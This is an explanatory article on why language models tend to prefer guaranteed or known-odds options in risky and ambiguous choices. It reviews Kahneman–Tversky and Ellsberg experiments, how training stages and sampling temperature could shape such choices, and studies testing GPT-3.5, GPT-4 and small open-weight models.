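# Why language models favour certainty in ambiguous choices, and how training text and human feedback contribute

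## The choices at issue and how a language model is trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Their developers then train them further to follow requests and give answers that people like. Users ask these models about decisions as well as facts, and some of those decisions have no correct answer, such as whether to accept a guaranteed sum or gamble on a larger one. In such cases the models often choose the safe option, and in some tests they do so more consistently than people.

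The usual explanation is that language models pick up human biases from the text they train on, and that fine-tuning then reinforces those biases, especially when the people who give feedback favour plausible replies over rational ones. Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* attributes this explanation to the researchers behind a 2025 study, *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*. In that study, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced, for 18 human biases.

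Questioning two finished models cannot test that explanation, because a finished model carries the effects of every stage of its training. The explanation is a hypothesis that the researchers brought to the study. The abstract of *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* gives learning from human data and feedback as the reason for running the tests, and in the preprint's abstract Chen and colleagues wrote only that the data and feedback "may be highly biased". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning in *Instructed to Bias* (2024), but they left open whether such biases come from the original text, the fine-tuning or both.

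### Three meanings of certainty

Live Science quotes the study's statement that "GPT-4 shows a stronger preference for certainty than even humans do." "Certainty" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Certainty can mean a guaranteed outcome, such as receiving $3,000 instead of taking a gamble. It can also mean known odds, as in a bet on a fair coin, where the outcome is uncertain but the bettor knows the probability of each result. If a stranger has bent the coin, the bettor no longer knows the odds. Decision theorists call this missing information "ambiguity". Live Science uses "ambiguous" more loosely, for tasks without a clear answer, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 may be a matter of taste, but it isn't ambiguous in the technical sense, because the question gives every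 probability.

Certainty can also be a matter of wording. A model can recommend the risky option confidently ("definitely take the gamble") or the safe option hesitantly ("I would probably lean towards the $3,000, though it depends"). So if human raters mark down replies that admit doubt, that would explain why a model sounds sure, but not by itself why it picks the $3,000.

Chen and colleagues used different questions to test for playing safe, avoiding ambiguity and overestimating oneself. They used a choice between a gamble and a sure sum for the first, an urn with unknown contents for the second, and for the third they asked the model to rate its confidence in its previous answer from 0% to 100%. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, also lists the three as separate findings in its press release *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), but a single explanation is offered for all of them.

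### The sure $3,000

The gamble comes from *Prospect Theory*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise. Later versions, including those for language models, usually use dollars.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, which is $200 more than the sure sum. Even so, 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose the sure sum.

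This was not a mistake. Risk aversion, meaning a preference for a safer option over a riskier one of equal or higher expected value, is to be expected in anyone for whom the first $3,000 matters more than the next $1,000. Someone who needs $3,000 for the rent has good reason to refuse the gamble. Expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, allows for this. It assigns each sum of money a utility, a number for how much the sum is worth to the person, who then chooses the option with the highest average utility. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $3,000 has a utility of about 54.8 and the gamble has an average utility of 0.8 × 63.2, or about 50.6, so the person takes the $3,000. The theory places very few limits on what people may want, but it requires their preferences to be consistent.

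Kahneman and Tversky tested consistency with another choice, between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This is the original choice, a certain 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility, this divides both options' scores by four and keeps their order the same, so nobody should switch. The square-root chooser now gets about 13.7 for the smaller prize and 12.6 for the larger, and still chooses the smaller. A bolder person who chose the larger prize before should choose it again.

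The algebra is short. Let *u* stand for utility and give winning nothing a utility of zero. Anyone who prefers the sure $3,000 has

*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000).

Anyone who then prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 has

0.2 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000),

and multiplying both sides by four turns this into 0.8 × *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000), the reverse of the first line. No utilities, however cautious, satisfy both.

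Even so, people switch when the odds are quartered, with 65% of the same respondents choosing the chance of 4,000 and only 35% the chance of 3,000. If 80% took the sure sum and 65% later took the chance of 4,000, at least 45% must have done both, and Kahneman and Tversky reported that more than half of their respondents broke the rule in one direction or the other. Random mistakes would move an 80% majority towards an even split, but would not ordinarily reduce it to 35%. Kahneman and Tversky called this pattern the certainty effect. People give an outcome extra weight because it is guaranteed, and that weight disappears once both options are unlikely.

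A variant in the same paper shows that presentation can strongly affect the choice. Respondents imagined a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to the second, which offered either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose between these options before the game began. Overall, they had a 25% chance of winning 3,000 or a 20% chance of winning 4,000, the same as in the quartered pair, yet 78% of 141 respondents chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which both options shared.

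People who prefer a sure gain often gamble to avoid a sure loss. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. A language model that imitated people faithfully would therefore choose the sure gain but avoid the sure loss. If it took the guaranteed option in both cases, it would be cautious in a way that these respondents were not.

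One question about a sure $3,000 therefore cannot establish a certainty effect in a model, however often the model gives the same answer, because consistent risk aversion could also produce that answer. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues asked about the sure gain and the matching loss, but not the quartered pair. Itzhak and colleagues used both the pair with the sure gain and the quartered pair, and measured how much more often a model chose the smaller prize when it was guaranteed. They also write that utility theory has rational agents choose the highest expected *value*, which is too strict, since it would make every risk-averse person irrational. Their measure does not depend on that claim, because a consistently risk-averse chooser would not switch to the smaller prize when it became guaranteed.

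### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard test for a preference for known odds in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other holds an unknown number of red balls, from 0 to 100. The player names a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colours match.

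Ellsberg asked people which colour they would rather bet on within each urn, and they typically had no preference. He then asked which urn they would rather draw from if they had to bet on red, and which if they had to bet on black. Most chose the known urn both times, while a small minority chose the unknown urn both times.

Choosing the known urn for a single bet on red breaks no rule. A player with no reason to expect more of one colour than the other should treat red from the unknown urn as an even chance, the same as from the known urn, and so may choose either. The player could also reasonably prefer the known urn if they suspect that whoever filled the unknown one put in fewer red balls. Ellsberg noted that his subjects might well wonder whether someone had rigged it.

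The conflict appears when we add the bet on black. A player who strictly prefers the known urn for red must think that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. If the same player also strictly prefers the known urn for black, they must think that black has less than an even chance there too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%, which is impossible if both are below 50%. No belief about the urn's contents is consistent with both preferences. The player is ambiguity averse, which means they prefer known probabilities for their own sake, apart from how favourable those probabilities are. Ellsberg added that one strict preference is enough to produce the conflict if the player has also said that the colour makes no difference in either urn, because that indifference already sets every chance at one half.

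All of this requires a strict preference, which a forced choice does not reveal. Somebody who thinks the urns are equally good may still name the known urn every time, out of habit or because it came first in the question. Offering a slightly larger prize for the unknown urn can reveal a strict preference. Suppose the unknown urn pays $101 and the known urn pays $100. Whatever the player believes about the unknown urn, at least one colour has an even chance or better there, so the unknown urn is the better bet on that colour. A player who turns it down for both colours is giving up money to avoid not knowing the odds. Ellsberg reported that people would pay much less for a draw from the unknown urn than for one from the known urn, even after a small sample from the unknown urn had come out half red and half black. A player who was free to choose the colour would have had no need to pay more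 for the known urn, since letting a coin toss pick the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Chen and colleagues gave the models Ellsberg's other example, which needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins on both bets, most prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. Adding yellow to both bets should not change which one a person prefers, so these preferences also conflict. The caution about ties applies here too, because a chooser who thinks black and yellow equally likely would give red and black each a one-third chance of winning, and either combination with yellow a two-thirds chance. A model that answers "red" and then "black or yellow" therefore fits the human pattern, but its answers don't show that it would give up even a cent to get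 the bets it chose.

Ambiguity aversion breaks the rules of the statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to cases where nobody states the probabilities, but whether this makes it irrational is disputed. Ellsberg wanted to cast doubt on those rules. He described sophisticated people, Savage among them, who considered the conflict and decided to keep their choices. His evidence was informal, gathered under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could point to a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. Ambiguity aversion has serious defenders as a reasonable policy, which is harder to say of switching between the 1979 gambles. Calling a model irrational for showing ambiguity aversion therefore assumes that Savage was right.

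### How a model gets its habits

Training begins with text prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In its public summary of the training content of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens. A model trained this way is called a base model. It has learned a great deal about how people write, including how they write about risk, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In early trials, Itzhak and colleagues found that base models would keep asking questions instead of making the choice.

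In instruction tuning, developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies, using the same next-token method as in earlier training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later training, describes the model as learning to produce answers "in the right shape". People can influence the model at this stage too. OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6, alongside public internet text and data from partners. If the example replies recommend prudence, the model learns to give prudent replies before any rater has compared replies.

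Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model using comparisons between replies. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those picks, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less computation, trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Developers use such methods for qualities that no rule can measure; *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLHF as a way to capture subjective attributes such as human preference. If human feedback teaches models to favour certainty, as the second half of the usual explanation holds, it must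 do so at this stage. A rater who reads advice to take the $3,000 judges only the text, without seeing how the gamble would have turned out, and will pick the cautious reply if it reads as more sensible.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program scores the model's attempts at a problem, instead of a rater judging them by taste. The program compares each result with a reference answer or runs some other fixed check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts these rule-based checks with the learned reward models of RLHF. The method suits a question like "Which option has the higher expected value?", because a program can confirm that the gamble's $3,200 is more than $3,000, but it doesn't suit "Which would you rather have?", which has no correct answer to check against.

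*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published the whole training process, follows this order: base model, supervised examples, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Other developers leave stages out. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum2 went straight from training on example replies to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, because every problem at that stage had an unambiguous test and a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* says that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning and agent work. A fine-tuned model has therefore not always been trained on human ratings, and if it hasn't, those ratings cannot be the cause of its caution.

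The stages also build on one another, so it is hard to tell which one caused a preference. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. If a model favours the sure $3,000 more strongly after training on human ratings, the earlier model must already have given that answer some of the time, and the ratings may only have strengthened an existing tendency.

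## What models choose when one option is certain or better known

Language models' preference for certainty is less general than the usual explanation assumes. Some models show it on some questions, but it differs between versions of the same product, and it can reverse when the story around a choice changes while the payoffs and odds stay the same.

### Sure gains and sure losses

Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of each test: a standard one from the psychology literature, one about inventory and purchasing, and one about other business operations. They sent each question 30 times to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each time in a new request so that no answer could influence the next. In *Managers versus ChatGPT*, co-author Kirshner puts the total at nearly 8,000 responses. The models showed the typical human bias in almost half of the experiments.

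Two of the tests offered a certain outcome. One was the choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with its matching loss. The other was a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second description gives the same outcomes as deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everybody does. These are the results for the standard versions:

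| Choice | People choosing the certain option | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $3,000, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 80% | No clear preference | Strongly preferred the certain option |
| Lose $3,000, or an 80% chance of losing $4,000 | 8% | Strongly preferred the certain option | Strongly preferred the certain option |
| Disease, outcomes given as lives saved | 72% | Certain option in 90% of answers, both descriptions together | Preferred the certain option |
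| Disease, outcomes given as deaths | 22% | Included in the 90% above | Preferred the certain option |

The table helps explain the finding that GPT-4 prefers certainty more than people do. Because 80% of people already take the sure gain, GPT-4's share could not be much higher. Its answers differed from an even split at p < 0.001, which requires about 25 of the 30 answers to be the same, so its share may have been only slightly above the human one. The wide gap is in the losses, where people gamble and GPT-4 chose the sure loss, so it was not simply reproducing the human pattern.

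Chen and colleagues judge the models' standard answers by expected value, so they call the answers for gains irrational and those for losses rational. But a single cautious utility function could produce both of GPT-4's answers. Paying $3,000 costs less on average than taking an 80% chance of losing $4,000 and removes the risk, so a cautious chooser has two reasons to pay.

In the operations version, a manufacturer could upgrade its infrastructure for an 80% chance of $4,000 in extra profit, or keep its current capacity and earn $3,000 for certain. Both models preferred the gamble. GPT-4 had taken the sure $3,000 in the inventory version, which also concerned company profit and used the same figures, so the same utility function cannot explain both choices. The inventory question describes the sure option as a "current, reliable supplier" and includes a warning about defective parts from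 the new one. The operations question presents the gamble as a way to expand. GPT-4 seems to have responded to these descriptions at least as much as to the money.

GPT-3.5 varied even more on the disease problem. It chose the certain option in 90% of its answers to the standard version, 43% for the operations version and 7% for the inventory version. This variation fits poorly with Kirshner's description of GPT as remarkably consistent across contexts, though GPT-4 chose the certain option in all three versions.

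### Two risky lotteries

A separate test of risk aversion contained no certain option. Chen and colleagues described two lotteries with equal chances of each payout, one paying $5.50 or $4.50 and the other $9 or $1, and asked which was better. Both average $5. A second question raised the $9 to $9.50, so the riskier lottery averaged $5.25. The researchers expected a rational chooser to split evenly on the first question and take the riskier lottery on the second. That standard is again too strict. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount values the safer lottery at about 2.23 and the improved riskier one at about 2.04, so they would still choose the safer one.

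In the standard version, GPT-4 rarely chose the riskier lottery. It did so 84% less often than GPT-3.5 on the first question and 93% less often on the second. GPT-3.5 leaned towards risk, so INFORMS's statement that ChatGPT avoids risk applies only to GPT-4.

The order of the options may account for part of GPT-4's result. The safer option came first in the standard and inventory versions. In the operations version, about emergency room nurse staffing, the riskier plan came first, and GPT-4's preference for safety was much weaker. Chen and colleagues' p-values correspond to 21 safe answers out of 30 on the first question and 19 on the second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that open-weight and frontier models tend to choose by position when two options are nearly identical. On its measure of whether a model treats identical investment portfolios alike, Llama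 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored zero.

This only raises a suspicion, because lotteries with the same average are not identical. The nurse question also differs in that it involves costs, and raising the higher cost from $9,000 to $9,500 makes the riskier plan worse on average, when the change was meant to make it better. Order alone cannot explain GPT-4's choices, because it chose the certain option both in the disease problem, where that option came first, and in the standard $3,000 question, where it came second.

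An earlier version of ChatGPT, from January 2023, behaved differently again when Chen and colleagues ran each test in ten separate conversations. When the two lotteries had the same average, it said in nine conversations that the choice depended on the person's tolerance for risk. When the riskier lottery had the higher average, it recommended that lottery nine times. In the test with the sure $3,000, it chose each option four times and neither in the other two conversations. It favoured a sure $5 over a 0.1% chance of $5,000 in six conversations, whereas 72% of people in the original experiment took the gamble.

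### Does a guarantee get extra weight?

Chen and colleagues did not include the quartered pair of gambles, so they could not test directly for a certainty effect. Their closest substitute was a question about Russian roulette, in which a player can pay to reduce the bullets in a six-chamber gun from four to three, or from one to none. Both purchases lower the chance of death by the same amount, one sixth, but people usually pay more to remove the last bullet, which makes survival certain. In the standard version of the question, both GPT models also favoured removing the last bullet.

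GPT-4 did the opposite in the business versions. In one, a company needed parts from two suppliers to make its product. Supplier X was late two thirds of the time and supplier Y one sixth of the time, and the company could cut X's rate to one half or Y's to zero. GPT-4 preferred to improve X. Chen and colleagues count this as a bias, because both investments reduce a supplier's chance of being late by the same amount, one sixth. But since the company needs both deliveries, improving X is worth more. If delays are independent, the chance that both suppliers deliver on time starts at 1/3 × 5/6, or about 28%. Making Y perfect raises it to 33%, and improving X raises it to 42%. In the other business version, about training repair technicians, the two improvements were equally valuable and GPT-4 again preferred the one that did not eliminate the problem, so it gave no extra weight to a guarantee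 in either case.

By contrast, a review of earlier studies, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024), reports that Binz and Schulz found a certainty effect in GPT-3, the predecessor of these models. Unlike people, GPT-3 did not switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, provide the most detailed measurements of how more recent models choose between sure sums and gambles. They tested small open-weight models: Qwen3 (4 billion and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1, and Olmo 3 (7 billion). Some of these can "think", meaning they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The gambles offered a 30% to 70% chance of winning, and their expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. One such choice would be $50 for certain or a 40% chance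 of $131, worth $52.40 on average.

With thinking switched on and neutral prompts, the smaller Qwen3 model showed almost no sign of risk aversion or the certainty effect. It took the gamble when its expected value was higher than the sure sum and took the sure sum when it was lower, switching sharply where the two were equal. Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight the model gave to each stated probability. The weights rose in almost a straight line, so a 60% chance counted for about 60% as much as a certainty. A certainty effect would have given every uncertain outcome less weight than its stated probability.

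Models that answered without thinking first often gambled at about the same rate whatever the gamble was worth. Calling such a model cautious or bold makes little sense, because a cautious or bold chooser would still respond to a large enough change in the payoff.

Tak and colleagues also report that thinking models follow the rules of expected utility more closely, including the rule that the certainty effect breaks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test of that rule told the models to maximise their monetary gain. One sample question was a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less would answer it correctly, including someone who would switch between the 1979 gambles.

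### Known and unknown odds

The results are more uniform when the odds of one option are missing. Chen and colleagues used an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. They asked two questions, one offering a bet on red or a bet on black, and the other offering the same bets with yellow also winning in both. Ambiguity aversion appears as a shift towards red in the first question and away from it in the second. GPT-4 made this shift in the standard and operations versions. The chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the answers to the two questions differ, were 39.5 and 37.3. For GPT-3.5 in the standard version, the statistic was 0.11, which indicates almost no difference. A preference for one position cannot explain GPT-4's pattern, because the pattern involves choosing the first option in one question and the second in the other.

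In the inventory version, an importer had to choose among mangosteen, durian and rambutan. Mangosteen had a one-third chance of becoming popular, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. The odds matched the urn's exactly, yet GPT-4 shifted just as clearly in the opposite direction, towards the unknown odds (32.3). Chen and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the cause must lie in the story about fruit.

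Some answers to the urn problem were simple mistakes. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT chose "red or yellow" over "black or yellow" in eight of ten conversations. In a typical reply, it added the 30 red balls to all 60 others, as if those were all yellow, and calculated a 100% chance of winning. Anyone who only tallied its choices would mistake this counting error for a preference about ambiguity.

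Tak and colleagues used a simpler design, close to Ellsberg's two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red from either urn paid the same prize, such as $30. They varied the prize and randomised the order of the urns. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, well above the usual rate in people.

Thinking had removed caution about gambles with known odds, but not this preference for the known urn. The smaller Qwen3 model, which had followed expected value closely, still mostly chose the known urn with thinking switched on. The larger Qwen3 model gave erratic answers that varied with the thinking setting. The Olmo 3 version without thinking mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared, which made it look indifferent between them.

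The smaller Qwen3 model, then, prefers known odds but does not prefer guaranteed money. An account of training that explains one of these results will not necessarily explain the other.

### What a tie can show

The two-urn design pays only on red, so it cannot show the conflict Ellsberg found between bets on red and bets on black. If the model has no reason to expect more of one colour, the two urns have equal expected utility. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that expected utility permits choosing any of the tied options. A model that always picks the known urn may therefore only be using a fixed rule to break ties.

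A rule for breaking ties would also fit the contrast in the smaller Qwen3 model. An expected-value maximiser would choose an option worth $52.40 over one worth $50, but when both urns are worth the same, something else has to settle the choice. Because the order was random, the models that kept choosing the known urn were responding to the description of the urns rather than their position, though how strongly is unknown.

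Even a weak preference could produce the near-perfect rate, because Tak and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the token with the highest probability. If the answer depends on one token, and the model gives the known urn a probability of 51% and the other urn 49%, greedy decoding picks the known urn every time. Comparing the model's rate with people's is misleading for a similar reason. When 70% of people choose the known urn, the figure reflects disagreement between people, whereas a model's rate of nearly 100% shows how consistently one model answers slightly different versions of a question.

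The experiments with emotion are also inconclusive. In people, sadness has been linked to weaker ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues tried to induce sadness in models in two ways. Prompting the smaller Qwen3 model to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often. Adding a pattern of numbers, derived from sad and neutral texts, to the model's internal activations made it choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large, and had a similar effect on the thinking version of Olmo 3. Tak and colleagues regard the second effect as closer to the human one. But an intervention that only made the answers more random would also move the rate from nearly 100% towards 50%, and this experiment can't distinguish that from neutrality towards ambiguity.

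Offering a small bonus on the unknown urn, for either colour, would distinguish a real preference from a tie-breaking rule. Asking for a price would also help, because it gives a number rather than only a ranking. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) used this second method with a different gamble.

In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen had to choose between sure amounts and lotteries in two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with no exchange rate. One lottery pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances. The sure alternatives include 8 Tenits in one question and 8 Tanas in another. A chooser could reasonably accept one of these if that currency were worth much more than the other, but should never accept both. If Tanas are worth no more than Tenits, the lottery always pays at least the value of 10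 Tanas, which beats 8 Tanas however cautious the chooser is. If Tenits are worth less, the same argument rules out the 8 Tenits. A model that took both sure amounts would be giving up value for a guarantee, and no utility function or belief about the exchange rate would justify that.

Even a genuine conflict would not show which rule of expected utility the model had broken. Helzner notes that choices between pairs of options cannot settle this, because some theories allow two options to be incomparable and others give up a different rule. He gave Ellsberg-style urns to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure how reliably their choices followed expected utility as he varied the randomness of their output. He states that his statistical model cannot test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that a chooser assigns definite probabilities to the unknown colours.

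### Differences between models and the training explanation

The models' preference for known odds in the urn choice is fairly well supported. GPT-4 showed it in two of its three versions, and so did most of the open-weight models. The strength of the preference is not well established, because the open-weight models faced ties and nobody offered GPT-4 a bonus for choosing the unknown odds. The models differed on sure sums. GPT-4 usually took them, GPT-3.5 often did not, and a small thinking model followed expected value. All these models are either from 2023 or far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is risky to assume that current products behave the same way.

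These differences are hard to explain if human feedback always pushes models towards safe choices. OpenAI fine-tuned both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human feedback, yet GPT-3.5 leaned towards the riskier lottery and GPT-4 towards the safer one. The models also differed in size and training text, and may have received different feedback, so the comparison cannot rule out feedback as a cause. It does suggest that knowing a model was trained on human feedback is not enough to predict which way it will lean. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to preference questions, and GPT-4 fits that trend for sure gains but not for sure losses.

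To support their hypothesis about human feedback, Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 became overconfident after human feedback. Before that stage, its stated confidence had matched how often it was right. The finding does compare stages of training, but it concerns how sure the model was of its answers, not which gambles it chose.

The replies contain one hint that the model was imitating people. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT often denied having preferences and described what other people would do. When it favoured the sure $3,000, it typically replied that most people would rather have the certain money. But when it favoured the gamble, it typically replied that people tend to choose the gamble because its expected value is higher, although most of the people Kahneman and Tversky tested chose the sure money.

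## Imitation of human text

The first half of the usual explanation is that models favour the sure option because they learn from text written by people, who favour it too. Text prediction pulls a model's answers towards human ones, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly. But people's writing about gambles is not a record of their choices, and much of the evidence for and against imitation depends on that difference.

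### What the training loss favours

In text prediction, training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second token after the first, and ln is the natural logarithm. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 100%, about 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

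Suppose the training text held 100 passages in which somebody chooses between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and suppose they matched Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, with 80 taking the sure sum and 20 the gamble. If the model gives the sure sum a probability of *p* and the gamble the rest, its average loss on the answer is

−0.8 × ln *p* − 0.2 × ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 99% it is 0.93, because each of the 20 gamblers adds a large penalty. The minimum is 0.50, at 80%, the only point where the slope is zero (0.8/*p* = 0.2/(1 − *p*)). For any split, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the text.

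A model that fitted these passages perfectly and sampled its answers from its probabilities would choose the sure 3,000 in 80% of its answers. If it also fitted similar passages about the same pair with both probabilities divided by four, it would choose the 3,000 in only 35% of its answers to that pair. It would show a certainty effect as large as people's without valuing money or disliking risk.

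In real training text, few people write down a choice between two gambles and stop there. Most go on to report what Kahneman and Tversky found, work out expected values in a textbook exercise, or advise a relative not to bet the rent money. Training moves the model's predictions towards the mixture of all these continuations, which could differ a good deal from 80 to 20.

### How a majority can become unanimous

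Users don't normally see the probabilities. They see an answer that software draws from them, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives the formula. Each possible token *i* has an internal score *u*ᵢ, and the chance of producing it is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the answers follow the probabilities that the model learned. Lower settings favour the likeliest token, and as τ approaches 0 the model always produces it, which is the greedy decoding that Tak and colleagues used. For a perfect imitator of the 1979 respondents, the results would be:

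| Temperature | Takes the $3,000 when it is certain | Takes the $3,000 in the quartered pair | Difference (bias score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 22% | 0.72 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

The bias more than doubles with no further training, so a model could look more biased than people simply because its operator chose a low temperature. This only happens when the majority choice differs between the two pairs. If 80% of people took the smaller prize when it was certain and 60% still took it when the chances of winning either prize were quartered, the human score would be 0.20, but a model that always gave its likeliest answer would take the smaller prize both times and score zero.

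Temperature can't account for all of the uniformity in real models. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a 2024 Wharton report, draws on 40,000 conversations with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. One question was the Linda problem, which describes a socially engaged philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people chose it in the original experiment, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023). In the Wharton tests, GPT-4 gave the biased answer in 98.7% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 8.5%. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, so GPT-4's must have been more lopsided than the human split.

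Later training may make language models more likely to repeat one answer. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked successive versions of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They counted a question as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. That was true of 17.8% of questions for the base model, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The temperature was 0.6 throughout, so it can't explain the rise. The questions didn't involve gambles, but the trend suggests that later training moves a model from sampling among possible answers towards always giving the most likely one.

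Even finished models often give answers that are far from unanimous. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

### What a model could be copying

A model could imitate human text in at least three ways. It could have memorised famous problems and their published results. It could apply the reasons people give for their choices to new gambles. Or it could repeat advice, which tends to be more cautious than people's actual choices.

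Memorisation is the easiest to test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested for it in personality questionnaires by prompting a model to reproduce an item from its number and by hiding a key word for the model to fill in. Researchers could do the same with the 1979 gambles. But a model may have memorised a problem without this affecting its choice, so a better test changes the problem's content and keeps its structure.

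Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the disease problem. Half of the trials used the textbook story and half used an invented one about logistics failures. Separately, half of the prompts named the experiment and half presented it as a routine task. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model took the sure option almost every time, for both gains and losses. When the prompt did name it, the model favoured the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, as people do. With the experiment named, the model took the sure option in 99% of textbook trials about lives saved and 38% of those about deaths, a gap of 62 percentage points, compared with about 50 in people. In the invented story, the gap was 79 points.

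A model repeating the published result should have shown the larger gap on the published story. It should also have gambled when the outcomes were deaths without being told the name of the problem, which is one of the best known in psychology. So recall doesn't explain why this model prefers the sure option by default. The model does seem to have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show, and to produce that result when cued. Bose used only one story of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 is only suggestive. The default was also fragile, since adding one sentence that described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others cut its choice of the sure option to about half.

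By contrast, the same study found memorisation when Llama 3.3 70B was tested on a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives a plainly wrong answer about the length of some lines. When the experiment was named and the model was told to be agreeable, it went along with the group in 46% of trials, compared with 4% when invented symbols replaced the lines.

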